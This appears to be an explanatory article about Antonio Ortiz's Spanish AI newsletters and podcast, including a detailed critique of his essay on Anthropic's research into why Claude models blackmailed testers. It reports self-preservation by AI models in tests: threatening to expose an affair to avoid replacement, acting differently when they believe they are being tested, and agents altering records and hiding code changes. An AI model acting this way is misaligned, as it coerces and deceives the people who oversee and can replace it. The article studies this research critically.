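# Antonio Ortiz's Spanish writing and podcasting on AI: Error500, Causas y Azares and Monos Estocásticos

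## Antonio Ortiz's three publications and their readers

Antonio Ortiz is a Spanish technology writer who works from Málaga and explains artificial intelligence to a general Spanish-speaking audience. He publishes two newsletters, Error500 and Causas y Azares ("Causes and Chances"), and since January 2023 he has co-hosted the weekly podcast Monos Estocásticos ("Stochastic Monkeys") with the journalist Matías S. Zavia. His essays on AI appear mainly in Error500. Causas y Azares is a reading digest whose recent issues cover books, politics and society.

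Ortiz came to the subject from the business side of online media. The headline of the me.sh profile page *Antonio Ortiz Medina* describes him as first a creator and strategy director of digital media and "now" an analyst, writer, populariser and trainer in AI. The rest of the profile is a machine-written summary and is less reliable. For example, its list of career highlights includes an FBI news page. According to the summary, he has a background in engineering and ties to the University of Málaga, and has given a TED talk on the power of AI. Ortiz uses the same, more modest author line for both newsletters: "No sabemos gran cosa, vamos saliendo del paso" (roughly, "We don't know much, we're muddling through").

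### Error500

Error500 is a blog and newsletter on Substack, which publishes each piece on the web and emails it to subscribers. Every issue is free. In his tagline, Ortiz describes it as technology analysis, with trends, news and commentary on the digital world, innovation and artificial intelligence.

Error500's age is harder to establish. Reletter, a newsletter directory, dates the publication to about 2022 in its September 2026 *Error500* entry, but also counts 6,885 issues. At the two issues a week that Reletter lists, that many would take 66 years, and even daily posts would take almost nineteen. Most likely, the Substack newsletter began in 2022 and the count includes the archive of a much older and busier blog, which Ortiz carried over. If so, the blog is well over a decade old, though the exact year it began is unclear.

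Twice a week also seems too high for 2026. The five newest issues in Reletter's list were 7 days, 13 days, 18 days, about one month and about two months old. Ortiz was publishing roughly weekly in late summer and less often before that.

Those five issues give a fair idea of the subject matter. In one, Ortiz says he thinks he has caught a columnist at a major Spanish newspaper publishing pieces written largely with Claude, the chatbot of the American company Anthropic. Another discusses Anthropic's plan to put an invisible mark in Claude's text. A third argues against AI glasses with cameras and begins with Ortiz rereading his own predictions from October 2024. A fourth starts from the tasks he hands over to AI software. The newest, *Qué vio Ilya* ("What Ilya saw"), opens with a line about paranoia from Saul Bellow's novel *Mr. Sammler's Planet* and Ortiz's admission that conspiracy theories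 attract him more and more. He usually starts with something he has read, noticed or once got wrong, and turns to the technology a sentence or two later.

Error500's *Claude es chantajista porque el mundo le hizo así* ("Claude is a blackmailer because the world made it that way"), from May 2026, is a complete example of the format, with a two-sentence summary followed by about a thousand words. Ortiz made the pictures himself with Magnific, an AI image tool. He takes a technical document that Anthropic had published that week, quotes an earlier report by the company in Spanish, explains the research in everyday language and then discusses what worries him about it. He addresses the essay to fans of AI model documentation and alignment reports, adding in brackets "disclaimer: existimos" (we do exist). He links to an old podcast episode for background and, towards the end, connects the news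 to themes he has covered before. So the essay assumes a curious reader with some patience, who may also listen to the podcast.

### Causas y Azares

Causas y Azares is also free and on Substack, and it comes out on Sundays. Ortiz describes it as a Sunday paper with the week's best reading, important subjects that get little attention, "y alguna obsesión" (and the odd obsession). Reletter's *Causas y Azares* entry, from the first half of 2026, lists 270 issues. At one issue a week, it would have started around the beginning of 2021, or earlier if Ortiz has skipped weeks.

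Each of the four issues in that entry has an essay-like title and opens with the three links that readers of the previous issue clicked most. *Lo que perdemos cuando dejamos de leer libros largos* ("What we lose when we stop reading long books") opens with pieces on being posh, on the everyday and the sentimental, and on a war within moral psychology. The issue before it is billed as covering the most important dividing line in politics today, and its opening links are about fun with maps, what people earn in Spain and the fall of Venice. A third takes its title from a McDonald's salad and from the economists' distinction between stated preferences (what people say they want) and revealed preferences (what they choose). The fourth is about symbolic capital, the sociologists' term for prestige, and why people can give up tobacco but not university. Two of the four opening lists include a link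 about 23-F, the failed Spanish coup of 23 February 1981.

None of the four titles or twelve favourite links is about AI, which is plainly not the newsletter's focus. Four issues out of 270 cannot prove that Ortiz never links to articles on the subject, and a weekly reading digest in 2026 could hardly avoid it altogether. The most-clicked lists also give a little information about the newsletter's readers, who in those weeks clicked on links about Spanish history, salaries and degrees that lead to jobs.

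Another Substack newsletter is also called *Causas y Azares*. Pablo Gerchunoff and Roy Hora, two Argentine historians who have no part in Ortiz's newsletter, use it to publish short articles and dialogues on political problems seen through history. They started it around June 2026, according to its Reletter entry. Ortiz's digest also covers politics and history, so a search for the title can easily turn up the wrong newsletter.

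### Monos Estocásticos

*Monos Estocásticos*, the podcast, is the youngest of the three. Pod Engine, a podcast directory, dates its first episode to 15 January 2023, a few weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Early that year, the hosts of Cupertino, a podcast about Apple that Zavia also co-presents, used their episode notes on the podcast site Mumbler to urge listeners to subscribe to the new programme. It therefore had an existing audience of technology listeners to draw on from the start.

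Ortiz and Zavia release an episode of Monos Estocásticos every Thursday, in which they discuss the week's AI news and joke a good deal. The show is free and has sponsors. Episodes in the fifth season are long. *Claude trae un avance criptográfico clave* ("Claude brings a key cryptographic advance"), published on 3 December 2026, lasts an hour and 31 minutes, and the previous episode, *Una IA demuestra la hipótesis de Riemann mientras Jensen Huang se depilaba*, lasts an hour and 25. The hosts also run a free Telegram club for listeners.

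### How many people read and listen

Reletter shows subscriber numbers, the best measure of a newsletter's readership, only to paying customers. For free, it shows two unlabelled figures beside each issue, apparently likes and comments. The five Error500 issues of summer 2026 drew between 23 and 48 likes and between 1 and 12 comments. The four issues of Causas y Azares drew between 30 and 42 likes and between 3 and 11 comments. Likes averaged 40 for Error500 and about 36 for Causas y Azares, so neither newsletter stands out as more popular.

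A like shows that someone opened the piece and pressed a button. Most newsletter readers never do, and many read in their email without visiting the site, so 40 likes could come from a readership of several hundred or many thousands. Comments are even weaker evidence. One reader's whole response to the blackmail essay was "Interesante! Gracias por compartir" (Interesting! Thanks for sharing). Time online does not seem to explain the differences in likes between issues, since the piece on camera glasses had been up the longest of the five and had the fewest. Reletter also reports that Error500 ranks on Google for 138 search terms, which indicates how easy the site is to find but not how many people find it.

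More figures are available for the podcast, *Monos Estocásticos*. Pod Engine counted 190 episodes in November 2026, while Rephonic, another directory, lists 140. Rephonic's count is almost certainly older, since the newest episodes it lists are from about November 2025 and a weekly show adds about fifty episodes a year.

The ratings are less consistent. Pod Engine has 209, with an average of 4.5 out of 5, and Rephonic has 307, with an average of 4.6. Podnews' *monos estocásticos* entry, stored in February 2026, has 254 with the same 4.6 average, and credits Rephonic for the data. Part of the difference comes from the sources each directory uses. Pod Engine's total consists of 206 ratings on Spotify and just 3 from the American edition of Apple Podcasts, where a show from Málaga is likely to have few fans. Rephonic displays reviews from Apple's Spanish edition, so its higher total is probably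 the better count of people who have rated the show. None of these totals is a count of listeners, as Pod Engine points out, and people who rate a podcast tend to like it.

Rephonic shows five written reviews of the podcast. Four give full marks, with praise for its humour and for making difficult ideas feel close, but one listener wrote two of those four. The fifth gives one star and is from someone who could not get the podcast to play.

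Pod Engine put the show's YouTube views at 165,749 on 3 July 2025. If that is the channel's total and there had been about 125 weekly episodes by then, the show averaged roughly 1,300 views a week. Views don't count distinct people, since the same listener may come back every Thursday, and short clips may inflate the total. The figure also leaves out everyone who listens on Spotify, Apple Podcasts or another audio app, who may well be most of the audience for a podcast of an hour and a half. It also predates well over a year of weekly episodes.

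Two further measures are less informative than they look. Pod Engine gives the podcast an "authority score" of 18 out of 100, but this includes a zero for social presence, even though monos estocásticos links to its accounts on eight social networks and messaging services in the notes of every recent episode. Rephonic lists the show's places in Apple's technology news charts for six countries, from 80th in Italy to 232nd in Canada. None of the six is Spanish-speaking, so the rankings are almost no evidence of how the show does in its home market.

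Ortiz has more than 6,000 followers on LinkedIn, according to his me.sh profile, though they may not read or listen to any of the three publications. The profile also links to an article on AI in radio by Gorka Zumeta, a Spanish writer on the medium. This suggests some standing among media professionals, but given the other items in the profile's list of highlights, it is weak evidence that Spanish-language media cite Ortiz regularly. Together, the figures are consistent with a loyal specialist audience and indicate its minimum size, but not its maximum.

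### The terms Ortiz uses

Ortiz writes for non-engineers, but he does not avoid the engineers' vocabulary, and a handful of terms come up again and again.

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, eventually producing a sentence or a page. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT are language models trained in stages to hold a conversation.

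Pretraining (*preentrenamiento*) is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict very large amounts of text. The training software hides the next word of a real passage, compares the model's guess with the actual word, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the guess a little. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The text comes largely from the internet and books, and a novel about a murderous computer is as useful for practicing prediction as an instruction manual.

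Post-training (*postentrenamiento*) is later training that shapes the pretrained model's behaviour through examples, feedback and rewards. In Error500, Ortiz explains it as the stage in which examples from humans are meant to steer what the chatbot does. He names the best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare the model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Ortiz sees a risk in rewards generally, writing that whoever rewards a result and leaves the model to learn how to get there is allowing the end to justify the means.

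Much of this work aims at alignment, which Ortiz calls *alineación* or *alineamiento*. This means getting an AI model to behave as its developers and users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. Those situations make alignment hard, because developers can check a model's answers to many questions before release but cannot test every situation that users will put it in.

This matters more with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps using software tools, with limited supervision. An agent might search the web, open a file, send a message, look at the result and carry on, whereas a chatbot answers and waits for the next question. In *Alguien tiene que tener la culpa* ("Someone has to be to blame"), one of the Error500 issues in Reletter's list, Ortiz writes that he delegates more and more to an agent called Hermes, and that much of what it does for him is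 content curation.

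## The essay on why Claude resorted to blackmail

*Claude es chantajista porque el mundo le hizo así* is about why, in 2025, an AI model built to be a helpful assistant threatened to expose someone's affair. Ortiz takes his answer from research that Anthropic published the same week. He writes in Error500, "Claude chantajeaba porque internet lleva décadas escribiendo que las IA chantajean" (Claude blackmailed because the internet has spent decades writing that AIs blackmail). He gets the main argument of the research right, but he mixes up details from different documents and is more certain of the cause than Anthropic is.

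### The blackmail tests

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. In the accompanying technical report, called a system card, Anthropic described a test in which the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it emails implying that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and sharing Claude's values, and more often when they implied that the values differed.

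The testers had designed the scenario to leave the model only two choices, blackmail or accepting replacement. When the model had gentler options, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred them.

The 96% in Ortiz's essay comes from a second report, later in 2025, in which Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers. Here the model played "Alex", an agent that monitored a company's email and had instructions to serve American interests. It read that the company was changing direction, that a new executive called Kyle would shut it down that afternoon, and that Kyle was having an affair. To close off alternatives, the testers implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive was out of reach. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 of 100 runs.

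That rate depends heavily on the set-up. It was 86% when the model had no instruction about American interests and its replacement had the same goals. None of the 16 models blackmailed anyone when there was no threat to the model and no conflict of goals. A plain instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage cut Claude's rate from 96% to 37%. The testers had also repeatedly revised their prompts to make two Claude models, including Opus 4, more likely to misbehave.

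Another experiment makes the results harder to dismiss as play-acting. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or in real use. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This evidence is suggestive at best because, as Anthropic points out, a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

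Ortiz combines the two reports without telling the reader. His "fictional engineer" and his long quotation come from the system card, but the 96% figure comes from the later test, in which the victim is an executive. He may have taken the number from the 2026 research, where Anthropic repeats it as "up to 96%". The error matters little, because 84% would have supported the same point.

Ortiz keeps several of Anthropic's qualifications. He writes "hasta" (up to) before the figure, stresses that these were extreme laboratory conditions, and quotes the passage in which Anthropic limits the worst behaviour to cases where the model has no ethical option. He loses others. Anthropic wrote that versions of the model "can be made to act inappropriately", but Ortiz writes that they "pueden actuar" (can act) that way, which leaves out the testers' effort to produce the behaviour. His quotation also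 stops just before the sentence in which Anthropic calls these extreme actions "rare and difficult to elicit" in the finished model. That description and the 84% rate can both be true, because blackmail was common in this scenario and rare across everything else the testers tried.

More importantly, the essay also omits the other companies' models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also had a blackmail rate of 96%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a rate of 80%. A reader relying on the essay alone could easily conclude that blackmail was peculiar to Claude.

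### Faulty rewards or a habit from pretraining

Ortiz then sets out the two explanations in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the short public version of the 2026 research. The first is that post-training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. The second is that the model already had the tendency after pretraining (Ortiz calls it a "pulsión", an urge) and post-training had failed to correct it. Anthropic now considers the second "largely responsible". The longer version, also called *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), starts from three hypotheses because it separates rewards in the training on good behaviour from side effects of the rest of post-training. The simpler list that Ortiz follows leaves out little of importance.

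Ortiz leaves out most of the evidence. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, and hardly any of it showed a model using tools, such as an email account, to act by itself. Anthropic later repeated a scaled-down version of that training on a smaller model and measured misbehaviour as it went. The rate fell slightly and then levelled off. If the rewards had been teaching the model to blackmail, the rate should have risen.

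Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a related test about sabotaging cancer research, and Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the name wasn't Claude. They think that in an unfamiliar situation the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it with whatever pretraining has made likely for an AI character. The name Claude makes it act more like the character it learned in post-training, though not completely.

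In a third experiment, they further trained a pretrained model on 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of invented stories in which an AI behaves well. Misbehaviour in the tests fell significantly, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

All this is convincing evidence that the behavior comes from pretraining, but weaker evidence that it comes from science fiction in particular. Ortiz reports that the researchers have concluded that the internet is so full of scheming, treacherous AIs that the model learns the script like any other, but Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. Their experiment added good stories to a model that had already read the bad ones, so it didn't test the effect of removing the bad ones. The internet is also full of people who use others' secrets to save their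 jobs, and a model might learn blackmail from them alone. Stories about kind AIs could help in either case.

### Training on the reasons

Anthropic first tried to fix the problem by training Claude on scenarios similar to the test. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios, known as honeypots because each contains a temptation to misbehave. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

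They then generated the answers again with an extra instruction in the prompt, for example to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and deleted the instruction before training. In both sets of answers the model resisted the temptation, but the new ones also discussed the ethics of the choice. Training on these reduced the rate to 3%. Ortiz accurately sums up this step as "no solo qué hacer, sino por qué hacerlo" (not only what to do, but why to do it).

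The "consejos difíciles" (difficult advice) data that he mentions next are quite different from the test. A user faces an ethical dilemma, such as having a reasonable goal that is easiest to reach by breaking a rule, and the model gives advice but never has to save itself. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of honeypots. Most of the benefit came from one step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the rate rose to 19%.

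| Training material | What the researchers measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, model resists | Average of three tests | 22% | 15% |
| Honeypots, model resists and discusses the ethics | Average of three tests | 22% | 3% |
| Difficult advice to users | Average of three tests | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents on the constitution, plus stories of good AIs | Blackmail test only | 65% | 19% |

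Ortiz describes the last two rows as a single method, in which three million tokens of advice "combined with" constitutional documents and short stories greatly reduced blackmail. The rows come from separate experiments with different starting points. Anthropic does use the methods together in practice, and Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains add up, so his summary is misleading mainly about where the numbers come from.

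He also attributes to Anthropic the slogan "La virtud, dicen, generaliza mejor que el mandar a obedecer" (Virtue, they say, generalises better than ordering obedience). The researchers compared good behaviour given with reasons to good behaviour given without them, not virtue to orders, and they recommend training on both principles and examples.

Ortiz infers from the year-long wait that the problem was hard to fix. But according to The Next Web (2026), every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. So the first fix took about five months, and the published explanation took a year. His inference still has some merit, because the first fix left the wider problem unsolved. Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5 and its sibling Sonnet 4.5 directly on honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 learned to pass the blackmail test, scoring near zero, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar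 situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

Ortiz describes the stories more carefully than some of the press. He writes only of short stories about AIs behaving well, which is correct. According to The Next Web, the fictional AIs face "the same kinds of cornering scenarios" as Claude did, but many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm.

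Ortiz ends by saying that he came away "algo reconfortado" (somewhat comforted), because making Claude less of a blackmailer had meant telling it better stories. He leaves out Anthropic's more guarded conclusion, in which the company calls the alignment of highly intelligent models an unsolved problem and admits that its checks cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action. A reader would probably also be less comforted after learning of a later set of case studies, in which Anthropic looked for new failures in simulated workplaces and found AI agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

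### Self-fulfilling misalignment

Ortiz connects the research to Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (March 2025), Turner proposed the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment, that a model behaves badly partly because its training text predicts that AIs will. Ortiz makes a much stronger claim, that the prediction alone "basta" (is enough) to produce a malign AI. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner describes the idea as still "pretty hypothetical".

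To show how this could work, Ortiz borrows an experiment that Turner cites. Researchers trained a model on descriptions of an AI called Pangolin that speaks German. When they later told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German. Ortiz concludes that the model's self-image is one more prediction, which depends on what it has read about itself. However, speaking German is a harmless habit that no later training was trying to remove. The experiment shows that the mechanism exists, but not how much it matters in a finished chatbot.

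*Alignment Pretraining*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is the most direct test. It pretrained several language models from scratch and varied how much of the text discussed AIs behaving badly or well. Extra documents about misaligned AIs led to notably more misaligned behaviour, while extra documents about well-behaved AIs cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened both effects but did not remove them. This is much better evidence for the causal claim than the blackmail research, because the study controlled the pretraining text. The models were small, at 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the added documents were synthetic, so the size of the effect in a model like Claude is unknown.

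The system card that Ortiz quotes also contains a smaller piece of evidence. Anthropic noticed that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts from that research had ended up in the training data. Anthropic largely eliminated the problem before release. The harmful text in this case was safety research, which complicates Ortiz's emphasis on fiction.

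The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, takes the other side. Its *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that post-training influences a model's alignment much more than pretraining does. Its example is Claude 4, which was trained on the same science fiction as other companies' models and mostly behaves like the helpful, honest assistant Anthropic trained it to be. For everyday chat this seems right. The blackmail test is awkward for the argument, since post-training had barely covered that kind of situation and Claude 4 behaved rather like a film villain. But three million tokens of good advice were enough to undo most of that behavior, which is roughly what the argument would predict.

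The differences between models also count against a simple version of Ortiz's story. Developers train on much the same internet, yet in the test where Claude Opus 4 had a blackmail rate of 96%, the rate was 15% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and zero for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The testers had tuned their prompts on Claude, which may explain some of the gap. Even so, what a developer does after pretraining, or how capable the model is, must matter a great deal.

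### Headlines, politics and cultural plurality

Ortiz also makes several claims of his own. The first is that Anthropic's habit of publishing worrying findings about its own product helps informed debate but hurts the company, because most people read only the headline and take the part for the whole. The coverage in May 2025 partly supports him. The title of Entrepreneur's *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down* doesn't mention a test, but the summary beneath it does. Fortune (2025) reported that the scenario left the model only two real options, so people who read past the headlines could learn the conditions. Ortiz's own headline, "Claude is a blackmailer", is in the present tense, although Claude models had started scoring zero for blackmail seven months earlier.

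Ortiz is grateful to Anthropic, but he also doesn't question the company's evaluation of its own work. Anthropic wrote the tests, ran the training and marked the results. It released the code for the 2025 experiments and lists the limits of its work at some length, but the figures for the remedy are its own.

Ortiz then argues that if pretraining can pass on a habit of treachery, it can pass on an ideology too. He thinks chatbots tend to be centre-left because the cultural classes who write most of the training text tend to be progressive. Developers all want the same high-quality texts, so their models converge on an outlook that is centre-left, socially progressive and in favour of the "abundance" agenda, an American political current that wants government to make it easier to build housing and infrastructure. His example is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Attempts to make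 it "anti woke" led to the episode in which it called itself "MechaHitler", but above all, he writes, they led to an AI whose existing tendencies were hard to change.

He gives no measurements for any of this, and Anthropic's blackmail research did not measure political opinions. The research supports the analogy only partly, because pretraining influenced Claude's behaviour where safety training was limited, in an agent working alone with an email account. Political questions are ordinary chat, which developers' post-training covers. If chatbots do lean to the left, the people who write and grade the example answers could be as responsible as the people who wrote the internet text. Grok is consistent with either explanation, since xAI evidently could change its behaviour drastically. A fair test would put the same political questions to a model before and after post-training, and repeat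 this for several developers. That would show whether the lean comes from the pretraining text and whether the models converge.

Ortiz's last worry is that safety filtering will add to this convergence and reduce cultural plurality as AI spreads through creative and intellectual work. He presents this as a fear ("temo una tendencia", I fear a tendency), and it is hard to test because he does not say whether he means removing texts before training or restricting what a chatbot may answer. The remedy his essay describes involved neither. Anthropic added stories and advice without removing the villains. Another reason for concern, which he does not mention, is that Claude wrote much of the new material to fit a constitution that Anthropic wrote. The moral education he finds comforting therefore comes from one company's idea of good character.

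### Catastrophic risk and *Qué vio Ilya*

Ortiz is calm about larger dangers in the essay. He calls the Terminator story an apocalyptic "meme" that has been very successful in human history, and treats it mainly as something that today's AIs have absorbed. He writes that asking humanity to stop writing about evil machines is no solution, and he expects the best laboratories to find a form of alignment that can cope with stories about dangerous robots. He does not estimate the chance of catastrophe or discuss human extinction or a pause in development. His sharpest warning is the more technical one about rewards in training, where he sees many situations in which an AI "se sale de madre" (gets out of hand).

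*Qué vio Ilya*, from September 2026, has a more ominous title. It echoes "What did Ilya see?", a question that became popular online after Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, joined the board's vote to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. People speculated that Sutskever had seen a frightening advance inside the company. Ortiz and Zavia had devoted a podcast episode to him in November 2024.

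The opening shown in Reletter's listing is about suspicion in general and does not mention AI. Ortiz admits that he likes conspiracy theories and quotes an exchange from Saul Bellow in which a man accused of paranoia replies that perhaps he is paranoid, but that this does not stop people from conspiring against him.

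## Essays on watermarks, agents, smart glasses and work

The four Error500 essays that Ortiz published before *Qué vio Ilya* deal with AI in everyday use. The directory Reletter shows the opening lines of each, which describe the event that prompted it and Ortiz's first thoughts. Reletter lists how long ago each essay was published instead of the date, so the dates here are approximate. The essay on camera glasses is from about July 2026, and *Claude, chivato* ("Claude, the informer") is probably from the second half of August. *La sospecha permanente* ("Permanent suspicion") and *Alguien tiene que tener la culpa* followed five days apart, in late August or the first half of September.

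### Glasses that record

The oldest essay is titled *El momento contra las gafas conectadas con IA que graban es ahora* ("The time to oppose connected AI glasses that record is now"). In October 2024 Ortiz had written that connected glasses could arrive "primero poco a poco y al final de repente" (first little by little and in the end suddenly), which echoes Hemingway's line about going bankrupt. He reread that analysis in 2026 and thinks some of it is still valuable, though he has reservations.

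This forecast is loose because it gives no date or number, and almost any successful gadget sells slowly before it sells fast. But many gadgets never sell fast, and smart glasses looked like one of them. According to the American digital-rights group EFF, the industry tried for about a decade to make them popular and mostly failed, until Meta's models went from niche to mainstream within a year.

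Survey figures support Ortiz too. Forrester's *Meta Connect 2025* reports that 17% of American adults who use the internet had used smart glasses in 2025, up from 4% a year earlier. In Britain the share rose from 3% to 15%. Trying on a friend's pair would presumably count as use, and Forrester still called the category niche. That description no longer fitted by August 2026, when Meta was selling millions of pairs, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s smart glasses raise some existential questions* (2026). The sudden growth therefore came within about two years of Ortiz's forecast.

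The main protection for people around the wearer is a small light on the frame that shows when the camera is recording. Some owners hide the light or alter the hardware. Meta says it has disabled the cameras of hundreds of thousands of tampered glasses and admits that this fight will probably never end, according to *Meta desactiva la cámara de miles de gafas manipuladas para grabar* (Handley, 2026). The number may show that Meta enforces its rules, but it also suggests that secret recording appeals to far more people than a few hobbyists. Even an intact light only helps passers-by who see it and know what it means.

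In October, after the essay appeared, Meta also admitted a fault that had made its glasses record conversations without permission. De Luis (2026), in *"Ya está resuelto". Meta admite un error en sus gafas inteligentes*, reported that a Reddit user had complained that a pair of Ray-Ban Metas was saving ordinary conversations with other people. Meta says it has fixed the problem. The wearer had not chosen to record anyone, so rules about good manners would not have prevented it.

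So far, the response has come mostly from the owners of particular places. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) lists schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues among those that have begun to ban the glasses. DEF CON, a large hacker conference, reportedly banned them without exceptions and told people with prescription lenses to bring another pair. Venues can introduce such bans quickly, but the bans don't protect people in the street.

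The best argument against a general ban is that the glasses can describe the surroundings aloud to blind and visually impaired people. The Irish Times columnist grants this but rightly answers that most buyers don't need such help. A ban would still do the most harm to those who do, since they can't simply switch to an ordinary pair. A narrower ban on saving recordings of strangers might work better. It would preserve most of the benefit, because the software needs a camera to describe a room but doesn't need to keep the video. It would not satisfy people who object to a company receiving the images at all.

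There is a reasonable case for the "now" in Ortiz's title. Consumer technology that seems weird often becomes normal, as The Irish Times points out, and a restriction is easier to introduce before most people own the product.

### The invisible mark in Claude's text

In August 2026 Anthropic announced an invisible watermark meant to inform readers, much as the light on smart glasses is meant to inform the people in front of the camera. Ortiz opens *Claude, chivato* by calling the watermark undoubtedly one of the summer's AI topics, and notes that new Claude models will mark files as well as text.

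Anthropic announced the mark on 11 August in a help page that did not explain how it would work. The technology blog Daring Fireball called the page "infuriatingly opaque" in *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How Claude Marks* (2026). Subscribers compared the mark to a scarlet letter and posted screenshots of their cancelled plans, and three days later Anthropic published a full article in reply, according to Qiaeru's *Claude will sign everything it writes* (2026). Ortiz had praised the company in May for its openness about Claude's faults, and by that standard the announcement was unusually poor.

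A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that readers do not notice but a detector can find. In one well-known kind, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then makes the words in one half, called the green list, slightly more likely. It divides the vocabulary differently after each word, so no word is always green.

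Suppose Claude has written "The results were" and is choosing between three words. Only "unexpected" is on the green list this time, so the software doubles its weight. The weights are now 40, 80 and 20, and dividing each by their sum, 140, gives the new probabilities.

| Next word | On the green list? | Usual probability | With the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| surprising | No | 40% | 29% |
| unexpected | Yes | 40% | 57% |
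| odd | No | 20% | 14% |

A single green word doesn't prove that a text is watermarked, since anyone might write "unexpected". The detector has the key, so it can work out the green list for every position in a text and count the green words. In 200 words written without the key, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation of about 7 (half the square root of 200). A count of 130 would be more than four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts.

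Short texts are much harder to test. If 13 of 20 words are green, the proportion is the same 65%, but this happens by chance about 13% of the time. Even at 130 green words in 200, an exam board that checked a million honest essays would get a dozen or more false alarms, so it would need a higher threshold.

The watermark also depends on the model having a real choice of words. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 99%. Even if all the alternatives were green, doubling their weight would only lower that to about 98%. This protects the facts, but leaves almost no signal in such sentences. Computer code has the same problem, because its grammar is rigid and names have to match exactly.

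Anthropic may use a different rule. The United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof* inferred a green list from published research before the company had explained its method. Anthropic has since confirmed that the watermark is in the choice of words, as Daring Fireball reported in a second post, *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026).

#### What European law asks for

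Anthropic is marking text because of Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act, which requires companies whose AI systems generate audio, images, video or text to make sure that software can recognise the output as artificial. The methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the current state of the technology. A separate code of practice sets out how companies can comply. According to UNU, it exempts texts of fewer than 200 tokens, which makes sense given the arithmetic above.

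Anthropic has signed the code and promises in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* to mark the output of every model launched in the EU since 2 August 2026, when the rules took effect. It attaches a signed label about origin to files such as PNG and JPEG images, a separate technique from the text watermark. Its text detector is available to regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers and educational bodies, among others, but not yet to the general public. Anyone can check a file's label.

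Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* reported that providers had until 2 December to make older models comply. Anthropic now lists 19 models with text watermarks. Some are much older than the law's starting date, so the watermarking extends well beyond the new models Ortiz describes. OpenAI was concentrating on images and audio at the time of the August announcement. According to Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency*, Anthropic was the first major AI company to implement the requirement for text.

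The law covers only the EU, but Anthropic applies the mark worldwide, so Error500 readers in Mexico or Argentina get it as well as those in Spain. UNU suggests that one global version is cheaper to build and test than two, which seems likely.

#### Why the mark does not identify the author

In *Claude Leaves a Mark*, the law firm Holland & Hart says the watermark is a sign that Claude processed a text, not that Claude wrote it. In the firm's example, a lawyer writes a brief and asks Claude to correct the grammar. Claude regenerates the whole text word by word, adding the watermark as it does so, and the result may carry the same kind of mark as a brief Claude drafted from scratch. Axios points out that press officers face the same problem when they use Claude to tidy or translate their own press releases.

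Anthropic accepts this and warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive" and that the ideas, or the original text, may have come from someone else. The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence, because the text may have come from a person, another company's model, or Claude in a passage too short to test.

The law treats the lawyer's case differently, because Article 50(2) exempts AI systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing. Anthropic adds the watermark at the level of the model, which has no separate setting for proofreading, so it marks texts that the law probably doesn't require it to mark.

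Some critics dislike the method more than the disclosure. Daring Fireball objects to a company changing word choices for any reason other than good writing. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* argues that AI companies see words as interchangeable. Anthropic says the watermark does not change the meaning, quality or readability of an answer, but its help page includes no measurements.

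The objection seems weak for text that Claude composes. A language model already picks partly at random among likely words, and some watermarking schemes only use a key to replace the source of that randomness, so each word is as likely as before. The objection is stronger when someone deliberately wrote "surprising", wanted only the commas checked, and got back "unexpected".

### A columnist under suspicion

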